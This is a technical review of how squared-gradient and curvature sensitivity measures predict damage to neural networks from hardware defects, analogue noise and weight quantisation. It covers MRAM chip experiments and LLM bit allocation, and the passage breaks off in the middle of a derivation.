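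The diagonal of H² differs from curvature because it squares each weight's curvature and includes interactions between weights. If two weights have curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and don't interact, noise with s = 0.1 gives mean squared slopes of 1 and 0.0001. The ratio is 10,000, although the same noise raises the loss only 100 times as much in the first weight as in the second. If the curvatures are instead 100 and 0.1 and the interaction is 3, the diagonal entries of H² are 10,009 and 9.01. Nearly all of the second value comes from the interaction, because disturbing the first weight changes the slope along the second.

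I_pert squares the slopes on single examples, so it contains I(w) as well. If the loss on each example is quadratic with Hessian H(x), the slope on that example at the disturbed weights is gᵢ(x) + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(x)δⱼ. Squaring and averaging give

I_pert(wᵢ) = I(wᵢ) + s² Σⱼ ⟨Hᵢⱼ(x)²⟩ₓ

The second term is at least s²(H²)ᵢᵢ, and it is larger if curvature varies between examples. For example, suppose a network outputs wx, has a loss of half the squared error, and fits every target exactly, so I(w) is zero. If x is 1 on half the examples and 3 on the rest, the curvature is 1 or 9, with an average of 5. For s = 0.1, the mean squared slope of the average loss is 0.01 × 5² = 0.25, and I_pert is 0.01 × (1² + 9²)/2 = 0.41.

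Averaging over disturbances thus helps most in networks that fit their data almost perfectly, where I(w) understates curvature. Reducing the noise level s to 0.01 would shrink the 0.41 to 0.0041, and in a network with a larger I(w), the curvature term could then be too small to notice. If the loss is close to quadratic, subtracting I(w), computed on the same examples, and dividing the result by s² recovers the curvature term.

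When defects are large, I_pert is still the mean squared slope among the disturbed networks, but we can no longer express it through H. A short, for example, is too large a change for the quadratic approximation, and it always moves a weight towards a large value, so the disturbance doesn't average to zero. For a stuck device, I_pert also depends on which derivative we use. The slope with respect to the programmed value is zero, because changing that value has no effect, but the slope with respect to the value the device is stuck at is generally not zero.

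### Pseudocode and cost

The procedure for K disturbed copies and N examples is:

```
for every weight i: total[i] = 0
repeat K times:
    v = trained weights + a new random disturbance
    for each of the N examples:
        g = gradient of that example's loss at v
        for every weight i: total[i] = total[i] + g[i]^2
for every weight i: sensitivity[i] = total[i] / (K × N)
```

With one copy and no disturbance, this gives I(w). The estimate requires KN gradient computations. For a language model with 8 billion weights and 256 texts of 256 tokens each, one copy takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, or half a minute on hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. A hundred copies, as Borders and colleagues used for their much smaller network, would take about 50 minutes. The running totals occupy 32 gigabytes at four bytes per weight.

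Drawing a new disturbance for every text instead of reusing each copy takes only 256 gradient computations rather than 25,600. The resulting estimate is noisier but still unbiased. For the same number of computations, drawing new disturbances usually gives a more precise average, because each computation adds both a new text and a new disturbance. Reusing copies makes sense when the disturbances come from measurements of a few real chips, or when an engineer wants to know how much the sensitivity differs from one chip to the next.

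## Does it predict which networks survive defective hardware?

The evidence that the expected squared gradient predicts survival on defective hardware is weak. Borders and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained to tolerate defects. The expected squared gradient, I(w), was lower for the ordinary networks, even though they did worse once their weights contained defects. Sensitivity averaged over perturbations, I_pert, ranked the two kinds of network correctly. However, computing I_pert requires running the network with simulated defects, which already shows how well it survives. Most recent hardware research instead uses sensitivity to decide which parts of a network should get the most precise circuits.

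### What a short does to a weight

Each of the 36 chips has 20,000 magnetic tunnel junctions in 100 rows and 200 columns. A junction consists of two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator. Its resistance is low when the layers are magnetised in the same direction and high when they are magnetised in opposite directions. Two neighbouring junctions store one weight, which is proportional to the difference between their conductances (one divided by resistance). The weight is 1 if only the first junction has low resistance, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if neither does.

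The network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researchers scaled and cropped the images from 28 × 28 to 10 × 10 pixels so that the network would fit on a chip. The network has 100 inputs, 90 hidden units and 10 outputs, so it has 9,900 weights and uses 19,800 junctions. They trained it 100 times from different random starting points, which gave 100 sets of weights, or solutions.

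The median chip had about 160 defective junctions, or 0.8%. Most of them were shorted, with resistances between 100 and 1,000 ohms. Suppose a working junction has a resistance of 10,000 ohms in one state and 20,000 in the other, so its conductances are 100 and 50 microsiemens. A weight of 1 then corresponds to a difference of 50 microsiemens between the two junctions of a pair. A 500-ohm short has a conductance of 2,000 microsiemens. If the other junction has a conductance of 50, the weight becomes (2,000 − 50)/50 = 39. The real shorts produced weights between 10 and 80. Junctions that still switched but had too little resistance produced weights between 1 and 10.

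At a failure rate of 0.8%, about 144 junctions in the first layer are defective, or 1.6 for each hidden unit. If they are scattered at random, about 80% of the hidden units have at least one. The damage depends heavily on where the shorts fall, because a single weight of 39 can easily outweigh a unit's other 99 inputs when it is on a bright pixel but has no effect on a pixel that is always black.

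The researchers measured the resistance of every junction on the chips in both states, then used those values to calculate the network's outputs in software instead of running the network on the chips. Repeated measurements of working junctions varied by less than 5%, so the stored values should be representative. The calculation would miss any errors that arise only when many junctions conduct at once.

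### Training for known and unknown defects

The researchers trained 100 new solutions for each chip, fixing every defective weight at the value its resistance would produce, so that the other weights could learn to compensate. The mean error was 5.2%, compared with 4.3% for ordinary solutions when working junctions replaced the defective ones, and about 4% in software. The 5.2% excludes three chips on which particles had damaged large areas during fabrication. The researchers also treated the second layer as free of defects, because including them caused a "crippling" increase in error. Borders and colleagues argue that this final layer is small enough to build from reliable conventional circuits.

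Other hardware research also finds that networks can adapt to defects present during training. *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) simulated a digit classifier with some of its memory devices stuck at their highest conductance during training. Its accuracy was 89.9% with 10% of devices stuck and 89.0% with 30% stuck. Adding the faults after training reduced accuracy much more.

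A solution trained around one chip's defects works less well on other chips, and a manufacturer of millions of chips cannot train a network for each. So Borders and colleagues also trained solutions on random defect maps. For every batch of 100 images, they generated 100 maps, each marking a random set of first-layer weights as defective. The number of defects followed the distribution measured on the chips, and every defective weight took the same value. They computed a gradient for each pair of image and map, then used the average of the 10,000 gradients to update a single set of weights. They repeated the training with defect values from 0 to 20.

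According to the published summary, the resulting solutions came within 2% of the software baseline on the chips. That baseline is the error of the same defect-trained solutions in software, and it rose towards 10% as the simulated defects grew. These solutions therefore made over twice as many errors as ordinary ones even on perfect hardware, but their performance varied much less from chip to chip. Chips with few defects did better with solutions trained on small simulated defects, so a manufacturer who can discard the worst chips may prefer those solutions. *Evaluation of Wafer-Scale SOT-MRAM for Analog Crossbar Array Applications* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for another magnetic memory, where too much training noise kept the network from reaching a good minimum.

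### The two measures give opposite rankings

To understand these differences, Borders and colleagues used the training images to compute the sensitivity of all 9,000 first-layer weights in 100 ordinary and 100 defect-trained solutions. They first computed I(w), the sensitivity without defects. To compute I_pert, the sensitivity with defects, they made 100 copies of each solution, set randomly chosen first-layer weights in each copy to 20, and averaged the squared gradients over the copies.

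| Condition | Solutions with lower mean sensitivity | Solutions with lower error |
|---|---|---|
| No defects | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Random defects of value 20 | Defect-trained | Defect-trained |

An engineer who used I(w) to choose a network for faulty chips would have picked the ordinary solutions, which had higher error on defective copies. Using I_pert would have led the engineer to the solutions with lower error.

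One reason is that I(w) describes the loss only at the trained weights, and a few weights with a value of 20 move the network far from them. Borders and colleagues describe I_pert as an average over a cloud of weight settings around the trained ones. Training on defect maps lowers the loss across such a cloud. Ordinary training never evaluates the loss there, so it does not tend to make the slopes small.

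I(w) can also be high for reasons unrelated to curvature. The defect-trained weights minimise the loss averaged over defect maps, so the gradient of the ordinary loss is generally not zero at those weights, which raises I(w). They also fit the images less well, which makes the gradients on individual examples larger.

The paper's plots of the loss support this explanation. The researchers moved the first-layer weights by up to 30 units along each of two random directions, which changes a typical weight by up to about 0.3 per direction. Without defects, the loss looked flatter around the defect-trained solution than around the ordinary one, although the defect-trained solutions had the higher I(w). The lowest point of the plot was also some distance from the defect-trained weights, as expected if the mean slope was not zero. Two directions out of 9,000 are a small sample, but the plots cast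 doubt on the paper's interpretation of I(w) as curvature.

### Does I_pert predict survival or just record it?

I_pert also depends on prediction errors. In the logistic model with one weight, an example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.99 contributes 0.0001 to the mean squared slope. If a defect reduces that probability to 0.01, the contribution rises to 0.98. A network that makes many confident mistakes when damaged therefore tends to have a high I_pert, whatever its curvature. This may explain some of the agreement between I_pert and the error.

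Computing each gradient also requires first running the damaged network on a labelled image, which gives the network's loss and its answer. An engineer choosing between two whole networks could compare their average losses and ignore the gradients. I_pert is more useful if it shows which individual weights matter on damaged chips, but Borders and colleagues did not test whether it does.

Their comparison is also small, since it looks only at the averages of two kinds of solution. Having 100 solutions of each kind makes the averages precise, but a measure unrelated to robustness would still have an even chance of ranking the two correctly. The simulated defects in the test were of the same type as those in training, with large values at random places in the first layer. It would be more informative to measure I_pert with one type of defect and see whether it predicts the error under another,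 such as weights stuck at zero.

The researchers had the data for a better test. On a single chip, the error differed widely among the 100 ordinary solutions, which they attribute to whether the defects happened to fall on sensitive weights. For each of the 3,600 combinations of 100 solutions and 36 chips, they could have added up the sensitivities of the defective weights and checked whether a higher total went with a higher error, but the paper reports no such comparison.

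Plain I(w) may not do well in this test, because a short changes a weight by far too much for a Taylor expansion to be accurate. The hidden units apply the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. Suppose a short changes a weight from 1 to 20 on a pixel of brightness 0.5, which adds 9.5 to the unit's total input. If the total was 0, the slope of tanh is 1 and the linear estimate is that the output rises by 9.5, but it rises by only 1. If the total was −5, the slope is 0.00018 and the estimate is a rise of 0.002, but the output rises from almost −1 to almost 1, twice as much as in the first case despite the much smaller slope.

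In a network this small, engineers can avoid the approximation by setting each first-layer weight to 20 in turn and measuring the loss. With 10,000 images, this takes about 2 × 10¹² arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can complete in seconds. This test doesn't measure the combined effect of several shorts, and it is impractical for a model with billions of weights.

Another approach is to prove a limit on the damage. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound how far a change in the weights can shift the margin between two labels. The bound holds for changes of any size. If every first-layer weight in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units changes by at most ε, the margin shifts by at most

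ε × Σₖ|xₖ| × Σₕ|aₕ − bₕ|

where the xₖ are the inputs, and aₕ and bₕ are the weights from hidden unit h to the two labels. If the sums are 20 and 90, a limit of 0.01 on each weight change allows the margin to shift by up to 18. A limit of 20, about the size of a short, allows 36,000. The guarantee is valid but far too loose to help here, because it covers the case where every weight changes by the maximum amount in the most harmful direction.

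### Giving sensitive weights better hardware

Sensitivity should be more useful when the disturbances are small and the engineer needs only a ranking. Hardware designers often need such a ranking because exact circuits take more energy or space than approximate ones. *Row-Column Hybrid Grouping for Fault-Resilient Multi-Bit Weight Representation on IMC Arrays* describes existing methods that move vulnerable weights to reliable digital circuits or rearrange rows according to how important their weights are and where the faults lie.

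A chip can make its weights more exact through write-verify, which reads back each value after writing it and corrects any error. Doing this for every device takes a lot of time and energy. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe SWIM, which ranks weights by a sensitivity derived from a Taylor expansion of the loss. It verifies the most sensitive weights first and stops when the network reaches a target accuracy. They report that a weight's size is often a poor guide to how much its errors reduce accuracy.

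Song, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) designed HyFlexPIM, an accelerator for language and image models that uses two kinds of memory cell. One stores a single bit reliably, and the other stores two bits in the same space but is noisier. They split each weight matrix into components, discarded the smallest, fine-tuned the network, and then stored the components with the largest absolute gradients in the reliable cells. They simulated the noise using error rates measured on real chips. With only two-bit cells, the language model BERT-Base lost 40% of its accuracy on one task. Storing 5% of the components in reliable cells kept the loss below 1% on that task and two of the other six, and the remaining four needed 10% to 30%.

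Choosing components by gradient gave better accuracy than choosing the largest components on both tasks where the two methods were compared. It also did better than choosing the largest individual weights, but that comparison is less clear because the network was not split into components. The results support using gradients in general rather than I(w) in particular, because the score uses absolute gradients recorded during fine-tuning. The simulated noise is also proportional to each weight's size, and for independent noise of that kind, w²I(w) would be the appropriate measure of a weight's contribution to changes in individual losses.

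Some designs use curvature instead. In *Sensitivity-Aware Mixed-Precision Quantization for ReRAM-based Computing-in-Memory*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025) divide the weights of image classifiers into strips and store each strip with either eight or four bits. They score each strip by multiplying its average curvature by the sum of its squared weights, which estimates the damage from deleting the strip. In simulation, their method reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for earlier work. The score is suitable for choosing the number of bits only if rounding errors grow with the size of the weights, as they do when strips with larger weights use coarser steps.

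Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026) make the closest use of the expected squared gradient in *SMART-AIMC*, but they apply it to each layer's outputs rather than to the weights. Their analogue chip design computes sums accurately, but the converters that digitise those sums introduce rounding errors. A 12-bit converter has steps eight times finer than a 9-bit one, so its error variance is 64 times smaller, but it uses much more energy. For each output channel, they average the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that output and multiply the average by the variance of the rounding error. They then place 12-bit converters where they expect the largest reduction in loss for the energy used.

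They tested this in simulation on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and which was 5.47 on digital hardware. On analogue hardware, with the same energy budget each time, it was 11.94 when they assigned the 12-bit converters at random, 7.33 when they assigned them to two types of layer already known to be sensitive, and 7.01 when they used squared gradients to choose. Assigning converters by layer type therefore achieved over 90% of the improvement that squared gradients gave over random assignment.

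The gain was much larger for a small image classifier, ViT-Small, whose accuracy was 68.3% with squared gradients and 41.6% with the rule based on layer types. No method worked on the larger ViT-Large at that budget, with accuracy at most 2.3%. With more 12-bit converters, its accuracy was 83.1% with squared gradients and 82.2% with the rule. These results are encouraging for squared gradients as a ranking. The disturbances also suit the theory, because SMART-AIMC models the rounding errors as independent with a mean of zero. The main comparisons do not show whether exact curvature would have ranked the channels better.

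Hardware also limits how finely designers can use a sensitivity score. In this design, 32 output channels must share one converter setting. The researchers sorted the channels by sensitivity so that similar ones shared a setting, and this worked almost as well as choosing a setting for each channel. Lammie (2026), in *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators*, concludes that splitting a network weight by weight between analogue and digital circuits would require overly complex wiring, and recommends assigning whole weight matrices to one or the other.

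Lammie directly measured the sensitivity of weight matrices in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Lammie moved one of its 49 matrices at a time to simulated analogue hardware and recorded the rise in perplexity, averaged over ten draws of the noise. One matrix in the first block raised perplexity by 33.1, three others raised it by between 11.8 and 14.0, and 40 raised it by less than 3. This method takes only 490 evaluations and does not assume that the changes are small. The results would be a good benchmark for squared gradients, but Lammie did not compute them. Testing one matrix at a time misses the extra damage that can occur when several are noisy together.

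Average damage can also hide rare failures. Qin and colleagues describe a search for the most harmful combination of device errors, with each error within the small range that write-verify allows. The worst combinations raised the classification error to nearly 100% on representative networks. Random sampling missed these failures even with 100,000 draws, although the average accuracy had settled by then. I_pert is also an average over random draws, so it could miss them too. Qin and colleagues suggest judging designs by the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of chips would exceed, because the worst combinations may be too rare to design for.

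Designers can also protect a network from stuck devices without knowing which weights are sensitive. *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance* (2024) describes a method that stores several copies of each layer and averages their outputs. In simulations of a 20,000-device chip, the method reliably tolerated up to 35% stuck devices. *XBTorch* (2026) simulated the same method with 20% of devices stuck. The method raised performance from below 40% to above 80%, within 5% of the result without stuck devices. Each extra copy needs its own set of devices, so the method loses some of the space savings that make these memories attractive.

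## How well does it predict the damage from rounding weights?

Squared gradients are good for finding the weights and layers that need the most precise storage, but less reliable for predicting how much damage rounding will do. Predictions came within about 15% of the measured damage for several language models, but one estimate for Llama 3.2 1B was about 1,500 times too small. Rounding is a good test of such predictions because engineers know the exact error in every weight, which they seldom do for faulty hardware.

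### Choosing the values to round to

A 3-bit format allows only eight values, but they don't have to be evenly spaced. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *SqueezeLLM*, choose eight values for each output channel, the group of weights that feed one unit. They look for the values that minimise

Σᵢ I(wᵢ)(wᵢ − Q(wᵢ))²

where Q(wᵢ) is the value that replaces wᵢ. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the damage that squared gradients predict. The paper calls I(w) Fisher information, but its formula uses the gradients of the ordinary loss on a sample of text.

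Suppose that weights of 0.1 and 0.3 have to share one value. If they are equally sensitive, the best value is their average, 0.2. If the first is nine times as sensitive, the best value is their average weighted by sensitivity, (9 × 0.1 + 0.3)/10 = 0.12. Changing the shared value from 0.2 to 0.12 reduces the error in the first weight from 0.1 to 0.02 and increases the error in the second from 0.1 to 0.18, so the sum of squared errors, weighted by sensitivity, falls from 0.10 to 0.036.

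Kim and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B, a language model with a perplexity of 7.08 before rounding. Rounding its weights to eight evenly spaced values raised the perplexity to 28.26. The table gives the results for values chosen with and without the sensitivities, when they also stored a few weights at full precision.

| Weights stored at full precision | Perplexity, ignoring sensitivity | Perplexity, using sensitivity |
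|---|---|---|
| None | 18.08 | 7.75 |
| 0.05% | 8.10 | 7.67 |
| 0.45% | 7.61 | 7.56 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so with no weights at full precision, using the sensitivities cut the rise in loss from 0.94 to 0.09. Most of this advantage came from very few weights. Storing the 0.05% of weights with the largest squared gradients at full precision (second row) removed most of the damage, even when the rounded values were chosen without using the sensitivities.

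Many other methods try to preserve each layer's output instead of the final loss. In this setting, that means weighting the errors by squared activations, without the gradient of the loss. Kim and colleagues found that this weighting raised perplexity by up to about 0.3.

A ranking of this kind needs little data. With LLaMA 2 7B, sensitivities from 10 examples and from 100 both gave a perplexity of 7.72, and those from a single example gave 7.89. The scale of the gradients doesn't matter here either.

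### Dividing bits between layers

Engineers can also give some layers more bits than others. Suppose that a weight matrix, or tensor, t has n_t weights with an average sensitivity of f_t. Each extra bit halves the rounding step and divides the variance of the error by four. With b_t bits per weight, the variance is v_t/4^(b_t), where v_t depends on how widely the weights are spread. The predicted damage to the network is then

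½ Σ_t n_t f_t v_t / 4^(b_t)

The aim is to minimise this with a fixed amount of memory. Raising b_t slightly uses memory in proportion to n_t and reduces the damage in proportion to n_t f_t v_t/4^(b_t). In the best allocation, a little extra memory brings the same benefit in every tensor, because otherwise moving memory from one tensor to another would help. The benefit per unit of memory doesn't depend on n_t, so f_t v_t/4^(b_t) must be equal for all tensors. Taking logarithms gives

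b_t = constant + ½ log₂ f_t + ½ log₂ v_t

If two tensors have equally spread weights and one is 16 times as sensitive, the more sensitive one should get 2 more bits per weight. Suppose the two are the same size and can use an average of 4 bits per weight. Giving both 4 bits causes damage proportional to 16/256 + 1/256 = 0.066. Giving the more sensitive one 5 bits and the other 3 reduces this to 16/1,024 + 1/64 = 0.031, less than half as much.

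Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025), in *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, derived this rule from the Fisher information and tested it on 11 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The rule saved up to 0.25 bits per weight and improved results strongly on 8 of the models. The other three were Gemma models, for which the Fisher information also failed to predict the KL divergence.

*SFMP* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to parts of a tensor. It rearranges the rows and columns of each matrix so that sensitive weights lie together, then divides the matrix into blocks of 512 × 128 weights. It sorts the blocks by total squared gradient and gives each one 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight. At an average of 2.5 bits, LLaMA 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 13.68, compared with 17.85 for AMQ, which searches for the best number of bits for each layer. At 4 bits the two methods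 were almost equal. For the 70-billion-parameter version, sorting took 30 minutes and AMQ's search took 44 hours. Some of the gain at 2.5 bits may come from using blocks smaller than a layer rather than from the sensitivities.

Nguyen and colleagues used squared gradients to divide bits between the layers of LLaMA-3-8B. At an average of 3 bits, perplexity was 19.3, compared with 402 when every layer had the same number of bits. But equal allocation did even worse at 4 bits, with a perplexity of 1,497. More bits should have helped, so something else probably went wrong in the baseline, which is a reason for caution about the 3-bit comparison.

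They also prove that a single sensitivity score per layer is enough only if adding storage reduces the damage in the same way in every layer. The bit-allocation rule meets this condition by assuming that each extra bit cuts the variance to a quarter in every layer. For compression that instead discards components of each matrix, they found that the condition roughly held in the small language model BERT but failed in LLaMA-2-7B.

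In *FAMPWQ*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that squared gradients at the original weights don't account for the noise that rounding adds. They round one layer at a time, recompute its squared gradients, and use the relative change as the layer's sensitivity. The objection is only partly right, since the usual formula multiplies the squared gradients by the size of the rounding error, though it leaves out any change in the gradients. The relative change is also a doubtful measure of damage. A layer whose squared gradients rise from 0.01 to 0.02 would score twice as high as one where they rise from 10 to 15, although equal noise would do far more harm in the second.

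### Correlation with measured damage

A good allocation shows that the sensitivities are useful, but comparing them directly with measured damage is a stricter test. In *FIT*, Zandonati, Pol and colleagues (2022) sum the squared gradients in each layer, multiply the total by the square of that layer's rounding step, and add up the results. They also round the activations, so they include the same calculation for those, using gradients with respect to the activations. This gives one number for each way of assigning bits to a network.

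The test used small image classifiers with randomly chosen numbers of bits, 100 for each of four combinations of dataset and architecture. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted damage and final accuracy, ignoring its sign. A value of 1 would mean the prediction ranked all the networks correctly. Batch normalisation rescales activations between layers.

| Dataset | Batch normalisation | Full prediction | Weights only | Size of rounding errors only |
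|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MNIST | Yes | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | No | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The prediction in the last column leaves out the gradients and still does fairly well, because networks with fewer bits tend to be less accurate whichever layers lose them. Including the squared gradients adds a lot in the networks without batch normalisation but only 0.03 or 0.04 in the others. In a larger test, with 50 versions of a network that labels the parts of street scenes, the full prediction had a rank correlation of 0.86 with performance.

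The measure predicts accuracy on training images better than accuracy on test images. In the last row of the table, its correlation was 0.98 with training accuracy and 0.90 with test accuracy. Zandonati and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, since they compute the gradients on training images.

They also compared squared gradients with curvature in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which are much larger than the networks in which Thomas and colleagues computed the matrices exactly. The two measures varied similarly across layers, though in one network they differed by a constant factor. Estimating the trace of the Hessian took between 28 and 894 times as long as estimating the squared gradients to the same precision.

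In *Not All Tasks Quantize Equally*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported a correlation of r = 0.88 between predicted and measured damage across the blocks of VGGT, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images. They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. Their prediction multiplies squared gradients with respect to each block's outputs by the squared errors that rounding causes in those outputs. The result therefore doesn't test whether squared gradients with respect to the weights can predict how errors in the weights affect the outputs. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted damage is the right size.

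### An estimate 1,500 times too small

In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the predicted and actual increases in loss. They rounded Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits using the method from *SqueezeLLM*, and the average loss rose by 0.100. The slope term of the Taylor expansion was only 0.0009, and the curvature term, estimated from squared gradients, had a magnitude of 0.00006. They concluded that the expansion is accurate only very close to the original weights, and that the combined rounding errors of a billion weights move the model outside that range.

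Their own measurements point to a different explanation. They also measured the loss after moving the weights only a fraction λ of the way towards their rounded values. If the loss is quadratic, the slope term shrinks in proportion to λ and the rest of the rise in proportion to λ². Subtracting the slope term from the rise and dividing by λ² should then give the same number at every λ.

| Fraction of the way, λ | Measured rise (millionths) | Slope term (millionths) | Remaining rise ÷ λ² |
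|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 892 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 89.2 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 273 | 44.6 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 18.1 | 8.92 | 0.092 |
| 0.005 | 6.68 | 4.46 | 0.089 |

The last column hardly changes, although λ varies by a factor of 200. The loss is therefore close to quadratic all the way to the rounded weights, with a curvature term of about 0.09. A Taylor expansion with this value would have predicted a rise of about 0.092, close to the actual 0.100. The error came from the estimate of the curvature, which was about 1,500 times too small.

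Hu and colleagues also report a measurement at λ = 0.001, but it is too imprecise to help settle the question. The rise in loss is about one millionth, only four times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near the model's loss of 2.3. They interpret the small steps as evidence for their view because the slope term alone becomes more accurate as λ shrinks, but this is true of any smooth function with a nonzero slope, since the curvature term shrinks faster. Even at λ = 0.01, the slope term is only half of the measured rise.

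When the layers are rounded one at a time, the curvature estimate is still about 1,000 to 2,000 times too small for each of the 16 layers. Interactions between layers can't explain the error, because the rises from rounding each layer separately add up to 0.093, and rounding all the layers together adds only 0.007 more.

The estimate may be too low because the loss was averaged over tokens. If the gradients for different tokens are uncorrelated, averaging makes the squared gradients smaller by a factor of about the number of tokens in the text. The paper describes calibration texts of 2,048 tokens but doesn't state whether the loss is a sum or an average. If it is an average, multiplying the estimate by 2,048 to correct for this gives 0.124, about a third too high instead of 1,500 times too low. Squaring gradients after averaging them over a batch of texts would also shrink the estimate.

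The rounding method probably also contributes a little to the underestimate. It puts the largest errors on the weights with the smallest estimated sensitivities. If some of those estimates are too low by chance, the predicted damage will be too low.

The paper's formula for the Hessian also has a sign error. It puts a minus sign in front of the averaged squared gradients, which would be correct for a log-likelihood but not for a loss. All the curvature terms in the paper are therefore negative, although a sum of squares can't be negative. Correcting the sign would barely change the overall prediction, from 0.0008 to 0.0010.

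The curvature estimate also ranked the layers poorly, which a wrong scale alone would not explain. Across the 16 layers, its rank correlation with the measured rise in loss was only about 0.24. It correctly placed the last layer, where rounding caused the most damage, among the top two. But it placed the second layer third, even though rounding that layer caused less damage than rounding most others. The layers were hard to separate because the largest measured rise was less than three times the smallest.

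### Adding up slopes along the way

Hu and colleagues propose a different measure, the post-quantisation integral, which avoids curvature altogether. If δ is the vector of rounding errors, the exact rise in loss is

L(w + δ) − L(w) = Σᵢ δᵢ × (average of gᵢ along the straight line from w to w + δ)

where gᵢ is the slope of the average loss along weight i. For a single weight with curvature 2 at a minimum, the slope rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 as the weight moves by 0.1. The average slope is 0.1, so the loss rises by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is also what the curvature formula gives.

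With the line divided into 32 intervals, the predicted rise in loss for Llama 3.2 1B was 0.1026, and the measured rise on the same data was 0.1024. With only four intervals, the prediction was 0.1042. The sum also splits the damage between individual weights, which measuring the rounded model's loss would not do. To score a weight, the method takes the absolute value of its slope at each point on the line, so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel.

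However, the method needs the rounded weights before it can start, so it can't choose how to round them. Hu and colleagues first round the model using an ordinary sensitivity measure, then use the new scores to decide which weights to restore to full precision. Starting from *SqueezeLLM* and using the same amount of storage, this lowered the perplexity of the 1-billion-parameter model from 13.86 to 13.30 at 3 bits and from 10.51 to 10.43 at 4 bits. The gains are small even though the old measure was wrong by a factor of 1,500, which we would expect if most of the error was a constant factor.

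### Predictions on text from the model itself

Lu and Ni tested absolute predictions with more care over the scale. Their method, described earlier, sums the loss over text generated by the model, so it estimates F rather than C. They computed ½ Σᵢ gᵢ²δᵢ² for each sequence of 256 tokens and compared the average with the measured KL divergence between the original and rounded models. A good result supports using F to predict changes in a model's outputs, but it doesn't show that I(w), with real text, would predict the rise in loss equally well.

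They rounded the weights to three formats. Int8 uses evenly spaced 8-bit values, with a separate step size for each output channel. Fp8 uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, which are more closely spaced near zero. Int4 uses evenly spaced 4-bit values, with a separate step size for every 128 weights. They fixed the predictions and scoring rules before the main runs, but came up with some of their explanations afterwards.

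Relative predictions worked very well on the first model, Qwen3-8B. Shrinking the rounding errors to an eighth of their size changed the ratio of measured to predicted KL by at most 5%. After calibration on int4 with groups of 128 weights, the predictions for groups of 32, 64 and 256 were within 4% of the measured values.

They also tried stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight up or down at random so that the result is right on average. For evenly spread weights, this doubles the error variance from d²/12 to d²/6, where d is the rounding step. The formula predicted that the KL would increase by a factor of 2.28, and the measured factor was 2.25.

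### When a few sequences dominate

The absolute predictions for Qwen3-8B were less accurate. The ratio of measured to predicted KL ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 depending on the set of texts, so the predictions were 14% to 79% too high.

The reason is that a few sequences have very large squared gradients. The top 5% of sequences contributed up to 24% of the prediction. For example, if 95 sequences each have a predicted KL of 1 and five each have a predicted KL of 6, those five contribute 30 of the total of 125, or 24%. The average is then 1.25, and it depends heavily on how many of the five rare sequences the sample includes.

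Lu and Ni therefore dropped the largest 5% of the predictions and, separately, the largest 5% of the measured values. On Qwen3-8B, all the ratios were then between 0.95 and 1.08. Because they had chosen this method after seeing the data, they tested it again on two new models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B. The measured KL was within 15% of the prediction in 10 of 12 cases. These cases count each of six combinations of model and format twice, once for each gradient precision, so the result amounts to five successes out of six. The trimmed average also describes only typical sequences, so it would be a poor guide to rare large failures.

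The one combination that failed was int4 on OLMo-2, where the measured KL was 1.35 times the prediction. Here the rounding errors really were too large for the quadratic approximation. When the researchers shrank the errors to an eighth, the ratio fell to 1.05. The amount of damage gave no warning of this. Int4 caused a KL of 20.6 nats per sequence in OLMo-2 and 29.7 in Qwen3-8B, where the approximation held. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.)

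### Gradients in low precision

In an earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B, the predicted damage was about four times the measured damage. Lu and Ni reproduced the result and traced the overestimate to bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. For most sequences, the predictions in bf16 and in 32-bit arithmetic agreed. For a few, rounding errors grew from layer to layer during backpropagation, and squaring the gradients magnified them further.

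In the worst sequence, the bf16 value was up to 1,582 times the correct one. That sequence alone could produce the whole discrepancy. If 511 sequences have a value of 1 and one has 1,582, the average is 4.1.

Dropping the three sequences flagged in advance brought the ratios of measured to predicted KL to between 0.98 and 1.16. Using 32-bit arithmetic for the lower half of the backward pass also removed nearly all the error. OLMo-2 had no such sequences, so the same code may work on one model and fail on another.

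### Testing the diagonal approximation

Among ordinary language models, the prediction failed worst for Qwen3-32B. The trimmed predictions were accurate to within 15% for int8 and fp8, but the measured KL for int4 was 5.2 times the prediction. Shrinking the rounding errors to a quarter of their size only reduced the ratio to 4.0, so their size was not the main problem.

The formula ½ Σᵢ gᵢ²δᵢ² ignores interactions between weights. To include them within a tensor, Lu and Ni add up the products gᵢδᵢ over the whole tensor before squaring:

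(Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ)² = Σᵢ gᵢ²δᵢ² + cross terms

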